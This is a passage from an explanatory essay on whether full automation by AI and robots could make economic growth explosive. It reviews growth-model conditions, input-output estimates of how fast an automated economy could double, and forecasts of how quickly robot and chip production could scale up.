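So far, artificial workers have only made things. Growth can accelerate if they also do research, and whether it does depends on two numbers. Let $d$ describe returns in production, so that doubling every input the economy can build multiplies output by $2^d$. Let $r$ describe returns to research, so that doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by $2^r$. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if

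$$r + d > 1$$

A study by Bloom and colleagues, which measured how much research it takes to keep American productivity growing, implies an $r$ of about 0.32. At that value, doubling research effort would eventually improve technology by about 25%. If $d$ is 1, doubling all machines, workers and researchers also doubles production at any given level of technology, so with the better technology, output eventually rises 2.5-fold. Because output grows by more than inputs, the economy can double its inputs again in less time than before, and growth accelerates. Growth would still accelerate if land and other fixed inputs reduced $d$ to 0.7.

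This helps explain why growth isn't accelerating now. Machines are the only input to production that the economy can readily build more of, so $d$ is about one third. Most research also still needs people.

| What machines can do | Result if $r = 0.32$ |
|---|---|
| Research, but not production | $r + d$ is about 0.65, so growth speeds up and then slows again |
| Production, but not research | Fast growth that accelerates only slightly |
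| Both | $r + d$ is about 1.32, so growth keeps accelerating |

If machines did all production while human researchers improved technology by 1% a year, the growth rate would also rise by about 1% a year, for example from 30% to about 33% over a decade.

Automating research alone would have a smaller lasting effect. In Trammell and Korinek's example, technology would eventually improve at half the rate of population growth, rather than a third. But the temporary effect could be large. They estimate that if AI were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of people doing research worldwide. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research on that scale might produce the robots needed to automate everything else.

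In other theories, more researchers don't help much. Some discoveries may depend on experiments that scientists must do one after another, which limits the speed of progress however many scientists there are. Or firms may invest less in research if rivals can overtake each invention before it has earned back its cost. Trammell and Korinek note that the data behind Bloom and colleagues' estimate can't easily distinguish the first of these theories from the standard one. If progress has this speed limit, full automation would still make growth fast, but research would do little to accelerate it.

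### Feedback from AI research

Returns to research vary widely between fields. The number of people doing semiconductor research has grown only about a fifth as fast as chip efficiency. Trammell and Korinek say this implies an $r$ of about 5 if the industry hasn't benefited from discoveries made elsewhere. AI software also seems to have high returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI.

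When $r$ is above 1, research can accelerate even without economic growth. Better AI software can do the work of more researchers, and that work improves the software further. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that if returns stayed this high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than it does now within about a year and a half of full automation.

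They also list several possible obstacles. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and may need more of it as models grow. Training a leading model can take three months or longer. The estimates of $r$ come from limited data, and returns could fall as the easier improvements run out.

Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They conclude that the gains are not yet large enough to set off runaway progress but are probably approaching that point.

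Fields can also speed each other up. Suppose software research and chip research each have an $r$ of 0.6, too low for either to accelerate alone. Doubling the number of AI researchers would eventually make software and chips each about 1.5 times as efficient. Together, these improvements would let the same spending on chips run about 2.3 times as many researchers, more than the original doubling. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model this kind of feedback and, according to Chan and colleagues, find that fast enough automation of both kinds of research could in principle set off runaway progress even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

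Faster AI research affects the wider economy partly by making artificial workers cheaper. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, cutting the price of a worker from $15,000 to $1,500 makes each dollar of capital five times as productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same price cut raises output per dollar only from 0.56 to 0.79. A very large acceleration in software could therefore speed up steel or housing production much less, unless AI also found better ways to produce them.

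### Learning from work

AI may also improve by doing ordinary jobs. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which each task produces data that makes machines better at that task and sometimes at related ones. As machines improve, firms use them for more tasks.

If the stock of machines is fixed, the later stages of automation are slow. The share of tasks that people do falls according to a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. For example, people might do 10% of tasks after 10 years, 5% after 20 and 2.5% after 40. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but because machines are limited, it costs less to use people.

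In Farboodi and colleagues' model, if the economy can build more machines, output becomes infinite in a finite time, while wages stop growing. This happens even if each extra piece of data adds much less than the last and machines wear out quickly. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that data never goes out of date and that enough data would let machines do any task. The model shows how learning and investment could reinforce each other, but doesn't estimate how many years this would take.

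### Has growth accelerated before?

The history of economic growth offers some evidence for this kind of feedback. According to Davidson, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. A model that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to 10,000 years of data predicts that explosive growth will probably begin between 2034 and 2065, with 2043 as the middle estimate.

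The same model predicts much faster growth since 1900 than the world has had. Davidson attributes this to the demographic transition. The model assumes that higher output still leads to more people, so its dates are a poor guide unless AI restores that link. An earlier projection by Hanson also shows how unreliable such dates are. Its middle estimate was that around 2025 the economy would start doubling every one or two years.

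Davidson cites better evidence for the mechanism from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE. By 1500, the regions ranked in exactly the same order by level of technology as by original population, as we would expect if more people produce more ideas. The probability of this order arising by chance is 1 in 120, but the regions also differed in size, climate and much else.

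However, growth rose faster around the Industrial Revolution than Roodman's model predicts. This fits better with the view that a one-off change in society caused the rise. Davidson thinks both explanations are probably partly right, and that someone who believes in one-off changes would still have to explain why there won't be another.

### Can we trust these models at 30% growth?

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, shares Clancy's doubt that models of ordinary growth still work at 30% a year. It criticizes Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, for relying on these models, and argues that their predictions follow almost automatically from assuming that an economy can build its own workers.

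Part of the criticism is that the AK model is sensitive to its assumptions. Growth eventually fades if doubling all capital slightly less than doubles output, and accelerates towards infinity if it slightly more than doubles output. This is a serious problem for predictions about the distant future, but less so for the first several doublings. As in the example with a fixed share of 5%, most of the growth can remain even if returns diminish throughout a thousandfold expansion.

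Davidson found that most models of steady growth also need some quantity to have exactly the right value, often for no clear reason. Theory therefore doesn't give much more support to a forecast that growth will stay near 2% per person for another century than to a forecast of explosive growth.

The Foundation for American Innovation also expects returns to research to fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. This would prevent growth from accelerating, but it wouldn't stop an economy from copying factories and workers.

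The foundation's point about demand applies more directly to copying. If a pizzeria keeps getting more productive, it will eventually have customers who would rather eat hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza may not help it make hamburgers. The foundation expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that growth could stay at 30% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu raise a similar problem. Doubling the human population also doubles the number of consumers, but when the number of artificial workers doubles, the extra output goes to the same number of people, who may want better products and not simply more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth considerably harder if AI didn't also speed up research. But they point out that most people are far poorer than the richest people in their own countries. Giving everyone that standard of living would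 multiply output many times over without any new products.

They also agree that predicting explosive growth means using models outside the conditions in which economists have tested them, so they warn against high confidence. If AI becomes able to do nearly all human work, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that any probability below 20% is unreasonably low.

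## How fast could a fully automated industry double?

The growth models in the last section treat all equipment as a single quantity, as if a power station could replace a lathe. An economy that builds itself has to make both, along with the steel and copper that go into them. To estimate how quickly it could do so, Binder used input-output analysis, which starts from what each industry buys from every other.

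The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find such an economy's self-reproduction rate, which is the fastest it can grow if all its output goes back into production.

### An economy with two goods

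Imagine an economy that makes only steel and machines and needs no workers. A tenth of its machines wear out each year.

| Industry | Output of one machine per year | Steel it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | 40 tonnes of steel | None |
| Machine shop | 1 new machine | 10 tonnes |

An economy with 100 machines grows fastest with 20 in steelworks and 80 in machine shops. The steelworks then make 800 tonnes of steel a year, exactly what the shops need to build 80 machines. Ten of these replace worn-out machines, so the economy gains 70. Its growth rate is 0.70 per year, and if new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the number of machines doubles in just under a year.

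Any other arrangement is slower. With 50 machines in steelworks, the shops could build only 50 machines a year, and 1,500 tonnes of steel would pile up unused. With 10 in steelworks, the shops would have enough steel for only 40 machines.

For any number of industries, the condition is that each one makes just enough of its product for all the others:

$$x_i = \sum_j \left(a_{ij} + d_{ij} + g\,b_{ij}\right)x_j$$

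Here $x_j$ is the yearly output of industry $j$. For each unit of that output, the industry uses up $a_{ij}$ of good $i$, needs $d_{ij}$ to replace worn-out equipment, and holds $b_{ij}$ as equipment. Growing at rate $g$ also requires $g\,b_{ij}$ of new equipment. The self-reproduction rate is the largest $g$ that satisfies all the equations, and the solution also gives the best mix of industries. In the two-good economy, the equations reduce to $1 = 1.25\,(g + 0.1)$, so $g$ is 0.70.

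Suppose each machine needs a robot to operate it. If a robot takes a tenth as much steel and machine time to build as a machine does, and wears out at the same rate, growth falls only to 0.63 per year. If a robot took as much steel and machine time as a machine, growth would fall to 0.30 per year and doubling would take 2.3 years.

### The calculation for American industry

Binder solved the same equations for 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The figures for purchases come from government tables for 2017, the latest year with this much detail. Binder added official estimates of each industry's buildings and equipment, and of how fast these lose value (typically 2–4% a year for buildings and 10–20% for equipment). Private firms also depend on public roads, water systems and power companies, so Binder divided these among the industries that use them, which raised the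 total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

Two new industries supply the artificial workers, one making robot bodies and the other selling computing. Nobody mass-produces humanoid robots yet, so Binder put together a recipe from existing industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. A $30,000 robot working almost nonstop replaces about four people who each cost $70,000 a year, so replacing each dollar of yearly manual wages takes about ten cents' worth of robots. Replacing each dollar of wages, manual or not, also takes about five cents' worth of data centre. Production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

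If factories run around the clock with realistic downtime, the self-reproduction rate is 0.788 per year, and output doubles in a little under eleven months.

This doubling is of physical output, not GDP. On the fastest path, every industry grows at the same rate, so steel, electricity and machine tool output all double in the same time, and Binder doesn't need prices to add them up.

The cost of artificial workers matters more than Binder's article for a general audience suggests. The article says that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not affect growth significantly, but in the technical series the same increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time to 18 months. Extrapolating from those figures suggests that a hundredfold increase would lengthen it to seven years or more. A $3 million robot is hard to imagine, but plausible estimates of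 the computing needed to match a brain vary so widely that one could easily be off by a factor of a hundred. In a discussion of the series, Binder acknowledged that vastly higher computing costs could slow growth sharply, but doesn't expect them to last, because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

American industry doesn't seem unusual. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data and assuming free labour and current working hours. Apart from Britain and Ireland, whose figures are unreliable, doubling times range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, with the United States at 1.3.

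### Waiting for factories

So far we have assumed that new equipment starts work as soon as it is made. But in a factory that takes six months to build, the first steel sits idle for six months and the last for almost no time, so the average wait is about three months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

| Average wait for buildings | Average wait for equipment | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
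|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.79 | 10.6 months |
| 3 months | 5 weeks | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 5 weeks | 0.66 | 13 months |
| 1 year | 3 months | 0.57 | 15 months |
| 2 years | 6 months | 0.46 | 18 months |

Growth stays well above 30% a year even in the bottom row, where a typical building takes four years to finish. The effect of delays is limited because each month of waiting reduces growth less as growth slows.

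Binder's fuller estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines delays like those in the third row with costlier mining and energy. These changes lower the growth rate to 0.59 per year, which gives a doubling time of 14 months.

### What happens if people consume some of the output?

All these rates are maximums, because they leave nothing for people to consume. In a steadily growing economy, the actual growth rate is the self-reproduction rate multiplied by the share of output that goes into expansion, after replacing whatever has worn out. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the flow of goods and services to people would double every 20 months.

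Half is far more than Americans reinvest now. After replacing old equipment, they put at most roughly a tenth of their output into expansion. At that share, even an economy with Binder's central rate of 0.788 would grow by only about 8% a year. To grow explosively, it would have to put a third of its output into expansion, or about 44% with the delays and resource costs included.

Binder expects people to invest more once the returns are so high, and uses a standard formula for the growth rate they would choose:

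$$g = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\eta}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the self-reproduction rate, $\rho$ is how much people discount the future, and $\eta$ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. If $\rho$ is small, they reinvest about $1/\eta$ of their output. Estimates of $\eta$ mostly run from 1 to 2, which implies reinvesting between half and nearly all of it. Binder's illustration, with $\lambda = 0.59$, gives a doubling time of 2.2 years and growth of 0.32 per year, which is still just fast enough to count as explosive.

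Competition could push investment higher. If two countries start equal, with a self-reproduction rate of 0.80, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. But voters might not agree to live on a shrinking share of output for the sake of such a race, and governments could tax or restrict the build-out.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right, because the calculation assumes full automation, and we can't learn from a table of what steelworks bought in 2017 whether engineers will achieve it or what people will do with the output.

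### Production methods for an economy without human workers

Companies chose their 2017 methods to suit human workers and their wages. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates how much faster an automated economy could grow by choosing different methods, without any new technology.

Some costs would disappear. When a mining company buys lunch for its miners, the tables record lunch as an input to ore. Offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs also exist only because industries employ people. Binder is most confident about removing these costs.

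Equipment could also be less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when the economy grows by 3% a year. But an economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold in that time, and the machine would be a negligible part of the total for most of its life. A cheaper machine that wore out sooner would be a better investment.

Older production methods may let an automated industry double faster. Binder calculates that the self-reproduction rate of American industry, assuming free labour, has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, companies replaced expensive workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed for each tonne of steel. If robot labour costs about 8% of a human wage, as Binder estimates, a steelworks with many workers and little machinery becomes attractive again. Binder therefore used a computer to pick the cheapest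 method for each comparable product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, with construction delays shortened by AI | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without offices and other costs of human staff | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
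| Best methods from all five years, with every compatible saving | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of 4 to 8 months. If half of output went to consumption, the doubling time would be 8 to 16 months.

The lower rows of the table are much less certain than the upper ones. The AI model Claude estimated how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, and Binder says no empirical data supports those figures. The estimates for labour-intensive methods extrapolate from how companies respond to small changes in wages, but in this scenario labour costs fall by more than 90%. Only 97 of the 398 industries made products similar enough to compare across the decades.

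The growth rate also depends on the source of energy. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything used to make it. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that energy takes longest to pay back. With 2017 fuels and no human staff to accommodate, the economy's maximum growth rate is 1.15 per year before construction delays. If it ran on electricity from today's solar panels instead, the rate would be 0.48 and doubling would take 17 months. Unless solar power became cheaper to build, an economy that avoided burning fossil fuels would therefore lose more growth than it gained by not having to accommodate human staff.

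### How long would the first robot doublings take?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure in 2025 with much simpler arithmetic. In a note for Forethought that they describe as rough, they tentatively estimate that the first doublings of a robot workforce would take about a year each.

One of Davidson and Hadshar's two methods compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think round-the-clock operation would outweigh the cost of robot labour, and that expert AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four. They estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

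However, manufacturing can't double without more mines, power stations and roads, which need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. Binder's tables, unlike the simple ratio, include these.

The other method starts from a robot's payback time. A $100,000 robot that does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate because robots, like TSMC's chips, would cost more if manufacturers had to recover the cost of their factories quickly, and because building factories in weeks would be extremely expensive. These problems become minor at a doubling time of about two years, which cheap AI engineers might halve. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the other.

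As a check, they note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. Those industries could draw on workers and suppliers from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy can't do, but they also had to pay human wages.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory value. Arnscheidt also did early work on the project that became Binder's series, and Davidson commented on drafts of the series. Both studies use data from the same American statistical agency. The robot payback method is more independent, but its initial estimate is five months, and it reaches a year only after several adjustments that Davidson and Hadshar made by judgement. It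 would be fairer to treat the two studies as one main estimate, worked out once roughly and once in detail, than as two separate ones.

### Could later doublings take only weeks?

Later doublings could be shorter, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make things as they make more of them. If robots and their factories became twice as easy to build, the growth rate would double.

Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The figure is 1 to 2.5 for computer hardware, 2 to 10 for energy technologies and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips, a famous exception, have needed only 0.2. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

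Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the economy, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. The economy would reach 512 times its original size in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years without any learning. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, reaching that size would take seven years.

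Extrapolating further gives absurd doubling times. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that sunlight could power about a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have built so far. Continuing the learning curves to that point gives a doubling time of a few days on their cautious assumptions and less than a second on their most aggressive ones. They also warn that robots may get cheaper faster than the mines and factories needed to make them, in which case the slowest to get cheaper would hold back the rest.

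Living things are another guide to what is physically possible. Some bacteria double in hours. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in about a day under ideal conditions, since a female can lay up to a hundred eggs a day and each egg takes about a week to become an adult. Rats take about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as a limit on how fast robots could eventually double.

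But a fruit fly only has to make more fruit flies, and it starts with food that other organisms have already made. An industrial economy has to turn ore into lathes, chips and transformers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder makes a similar point about algae, the fastest of which double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. The comparison shows that no law of nature forbids rapid self-reproduction, but it is poor evidence of how fast machines could double when they also have to be able to make everything else.

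Today's silicon solar panels take about a year to produce the energy needed to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. In a study of solar power, Binder designed a thin system meant to last only one year, and added up the energy needed for its panels, cables, batteries and factories. Such a system could double in ten days to a month. The estimate assumes decades of further engineering, relies on perovskite solar cells that nobody yet makes at the necessary scale, and covers only energy. Binder thinks robots and chips might limit growth more, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, but finds their limits much harder to calculate.

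### How reliable is the one-year estimate?

The calculation is about physical quantities, but Binder's tables record dollars. A change in prices need not affect the result. If steel doubled in price in the two-good economy, machine shops would spend twice as many dollars on it, but steelworks would need half as much equipment per dollar of sales. These changes would cancel out, and growth would still be 0.70. Binder argues that the tables are detailed enough to track tonnes and kilowatt-hours closely.

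The calculation becomes less accurate when one category covers very different products. The 2017 tables, for example, put iron, gold and silver mining together. An economy building steelworks needs iron, but the calculation uses an average of all three.

A more serious problem is that official figures reduce the value of equipment as it ages. A ten-year-old lathe may be counted at a third of its original price while still cutting almost as much metal as a new one. An economy that doubles every year has to pay full price for nearly all its lathes. If each dollar of equipment in the tables represented $1.50 of new equipment, Binder's central rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.53, and doubling would take 16 months. The problem disappears only if a machine that has lost half its value also produces half as much. Davidson and Hadshar's ratio of output to factory value probably has the same problem.

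The assumption of fixed recipes is easier to defend. Companies could keep using the 2017 methods if they found nothing better, so the freedom to change them should only help, as it does in the third part of Binder's series. But fixed recipes also imply that the thousandth steelworks is as productive as the first, which becomes doubtful once the best sites and ores run out.

Binder also assumes that the economy starts with the best mix of industries. In the two-good economy, this means starting with 20 machines in steelworks and 80 in machine shops. An economy that started with 50 machines in each would need time to build more machine shops if it couldn't convert its steelworks. According to the turnpike theorem, an economy planning far enough ahead should move to the fastest-growing mix and stay there for most of the period, much as a driver on a long trip goes out of the way to reach a motorway.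 The United States today has far too little heavy industry for that mix, and Binder estimates that reaching it would take several years.

Advanced chips may be the weakest point. The tables list 398 industries, but the equipment data cover only about 70 broad groups, so each industry gets its group's average. A factory making the most advanced chips may therefore appear to need no more equipment per dollar of output than a much simpler electronics plant, which could easily hide a shortage. Averaging can also make growth look too slow, since the American rate falls from 0.61 to 0.54 when Binder uses just 45 industries.

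A reader of the series raised this objection, arguing that doubling the production of leading chips every year might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder replied that chips are such a small part of the necessary equipment, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, that an economy could make up for slow construction by starting more chip factories. The reader doubted that money could speed up such a complex industry so much. Binder remained sceptical of a chip bottleneck, but admitted to not having studied the question in detail and said the larger category might obscure one.

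## How quickly could today's economy build the robots and chips?

A fully automated economy might double in about a year. But today's economy would have to build the first artificial workers with its existing factories, power stations and people, and most of those factories make other things.

### What factories make now

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly production had grown since 2022.

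| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Production doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The robots most like a general-purpose worker are by far the rarest.

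Humanoid robot production kept growing fast in 2026, though the exact rate is uncertain. The research firm Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry group's count of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, and Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites the head of an industry body who puts the figure above 40,000. Companies also disagree about what counts as a humanoid. The market leader, Agibot, sells some models on wheels, and its rival Unitree argues that those shouldn't count.

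Counterpoint expects shipments to pass 50,000 for the whole year, about three times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025. At that rate, shipments would double roughly every seven months.

Few of these robots do the work that growth depends on. According to Counterpoint figures reported in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), about a third went to entertainment, 27% to research and collecting training data, and 19% to guiding visitors in public places. Factories worldwide received 12.8%, or about 2,800 robots in six months.

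Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, forecasts 500,000 humanoids a year by 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). Politics may slow the spread of robots outside China. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, four-legged robots and parts on security grounds.

AI chips are further along than robots. Nvidia's chips had a total computing capacity of about 10 million human brains in early 2026, and that capacity has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, it would match all 8 billion human brains in about eight years. But in Shulman's illustration for 80,000 Hours, adding 10 million H100 chips in a year would add only about 10 million brains' worth of computation, a small fraction of the human total.

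Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that these chips so far use only 0.1–0.3% of global electricity, and suggests that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. If chips kept doubling every ten months without becoming more efficient, they would reach that limit in five and a half years.

### What happened in past emergencies

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand for them would jump. Denain and Rivière looked for past jumps in demand for complicated products and compared how fast production grew before and after.

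| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold |

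In the cases judged most comparable, the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. For fighter planes, it rose from 1.25 to 2.8, a factor of about 2.2. A similar jump would shorten the doubling time to 10–16 months for mature products such as robot arms and drones, and to 5–8 months for four-legged robots. The 1.4–2.2 range leaves out the table's two extremes, rubber, which sped up far more, and drones, which sped up less.

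Denain and Rivière aren't sure whether wartime is an optimistic or a pessimistic comparison. Robots that could replace workers would attract far more money than tanks did, but wartime governments could order a car company to stop making cars. All of these cases are also limited as evidence about the whole economy, because a country can triple its tank production by taking steel and workers from other industries, but it can't double the output of every industry that way.

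### Factories and gears

Robot makers would need new factories before they could expand much. Building one in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, and 6 to 9 at best. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although an American car plant can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months.

Finding people to build and run the factories would be fairly easy. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year, about 600 times as many as in 2025, would take around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

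Precision gears are a bigger problem. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so each motor in a robot needs a reducer, a compact set of gears that trades speed for force. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. In Denain and Rivière's reference design, six are planetary gearboxes, which carry heavy loads in places like the thighs, and four are cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any.

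This ceiling is about 30 times the 2025 production of humanoids, so it doesn't limit production yet. It can also rise, because reducers need accuracy only to within micrometres, whereas chips need nanometres, and gear makers don't need the ultra-clean rooms that chipmakers use. Denain and Rivière expect production of reducers to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Dexterous hands would make any shortage worse. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

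If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. Making more than 15 million a year would require things to go unusually well. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories. They also leave out any help from robots in building more robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

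### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

*How quickly could robots scale up?*, by Todd, gives a much higher estimate, based on the weight of cars made each year. Factories make about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If car factories switched to robots and produced half as much weight, they could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years.

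Todd expects there to be buyers for that many robots because they should become cheap. In the solar industry, each doubling of production has cut costs by about 20%. At that rate, ten doublings of robot production would bring the cost of a $100,000 robot down to about $10,000. Since a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, he thinks the price could eventually fall to around $2,000.

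Todd's figure of a billion a year is higher than Denain and Rivière's 5–10 million partly because Todd allows five years and they allow three. But production would have to double every three and a half months to grow from 10 million a year to a billion in the two extra years.

Most of the gap comes from how each side measures factory capacity. Todd uses weight, and assumes that a factory able to make a tonne of cars can make half a tonne of robots. Denain and Rivière use floor space, and find that a humanoid factory makes about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. On that basis, converting every car factory in the world would yield around 80 million robots a year. Their figure is based on the production target of a single American robot factory, discounted by 40%, so a better-designed plant might make several times as many robots in the same space.

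Parts are harder to find than floor space. Building a billion humanoids a year, with six planetary gearboxes each, would require 6 billion gearboxes a year, which is 2,000 times current production. Car factories don't have that much spare capacity for precision gears, and Todd acknowledges that some component, such as a particular sensor, might limit production. He adds that without converted car factories, production would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion, even if it doubled every year.

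Todd also assumes more help from AI. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the build-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, partly because early robots could work day and night building factories. This could close some of the gap. But unlike his guess, the gear figures are based on existing factories, so Denain and Rivière's range seems the better guide for the first three years.

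### Why the first doubling takes longest

Robots also need steel, electricity and machines to work with, and today's economy makes too little of these to grow quickly. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to produce enough.

Binder begins with a simple model in which a small automated sector reinvests everything it makes while the rest of the economy sends it some extra investment each year:

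$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \lambda K + sY$$

Here $K$ is the automated sector's capital, $\lambda$ is its self-reproduction rate, $Y$ is the output of today's economy, and $s$ is the share of that output the sector receives. If it takes $v$ dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the automated sector becomes as large as today's whole economy after

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\lambda v}{s}\right)$$

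About 13% of American GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing. If the automated sector received all of that, total output would double in about five years. If it received only 0.1% of GDP, doubling would take about twelve years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 would delay the doubling by only about seven years because the sector soon funds nearly all its own growth.

This model treats all capital as interchangeable. A fuller version has 71 industries, each of which can produce only as much as its equipment allows, and assumes that people keep consuming at least as much as they do today. The machinery and metals industries double within months because they are so small now. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and expanding them takes a lot of equipment. Binder therefore uses utilities to measure the growth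 of the whole economy.

| Assumptions | First doubling of utilities | Next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Current equipment use, no construction delays | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Round-the-clock operation, no construction delays | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Round-the-clock operation, half-year delays | about 4 years | about 2 years |
| The same, with half of output invested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

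Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the limit is then how fast the machinery and construction industries can expand. Investing less slows things down, but even if people invested 30% of output and construction delays averaged a year, utilities would double within seven years.

Binder finds that taking apart existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. Americans own about $50 trillion worth, but people are using most of it, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

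The number of robots passes 20 million around year four and reaches the hundreds of millions by year eight. Binder points out that the early figures roughly match Denain and Rivière's. Both sets of figures depend on a sudden breakthrough in what robots can do.

The model is probably too optimistic about the start because it assumes that every job is automated on the first day and that a planner with perfect foresight decides what to build. Real investors would need time to notice the opportunity, and the first robot builders would still be learning. But companies may already have built much of the equipment by the time AI can do everything, which would shorten the wait.

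### People working under AI direction

During those first years, people would still do most of the physical work. Binder expects factory employment might even rise for a while, as investors competed for machines and idle plants restarted. AI could make these workers much more productive, because it will probably learn to plan and supervise physical work before robots can do it.

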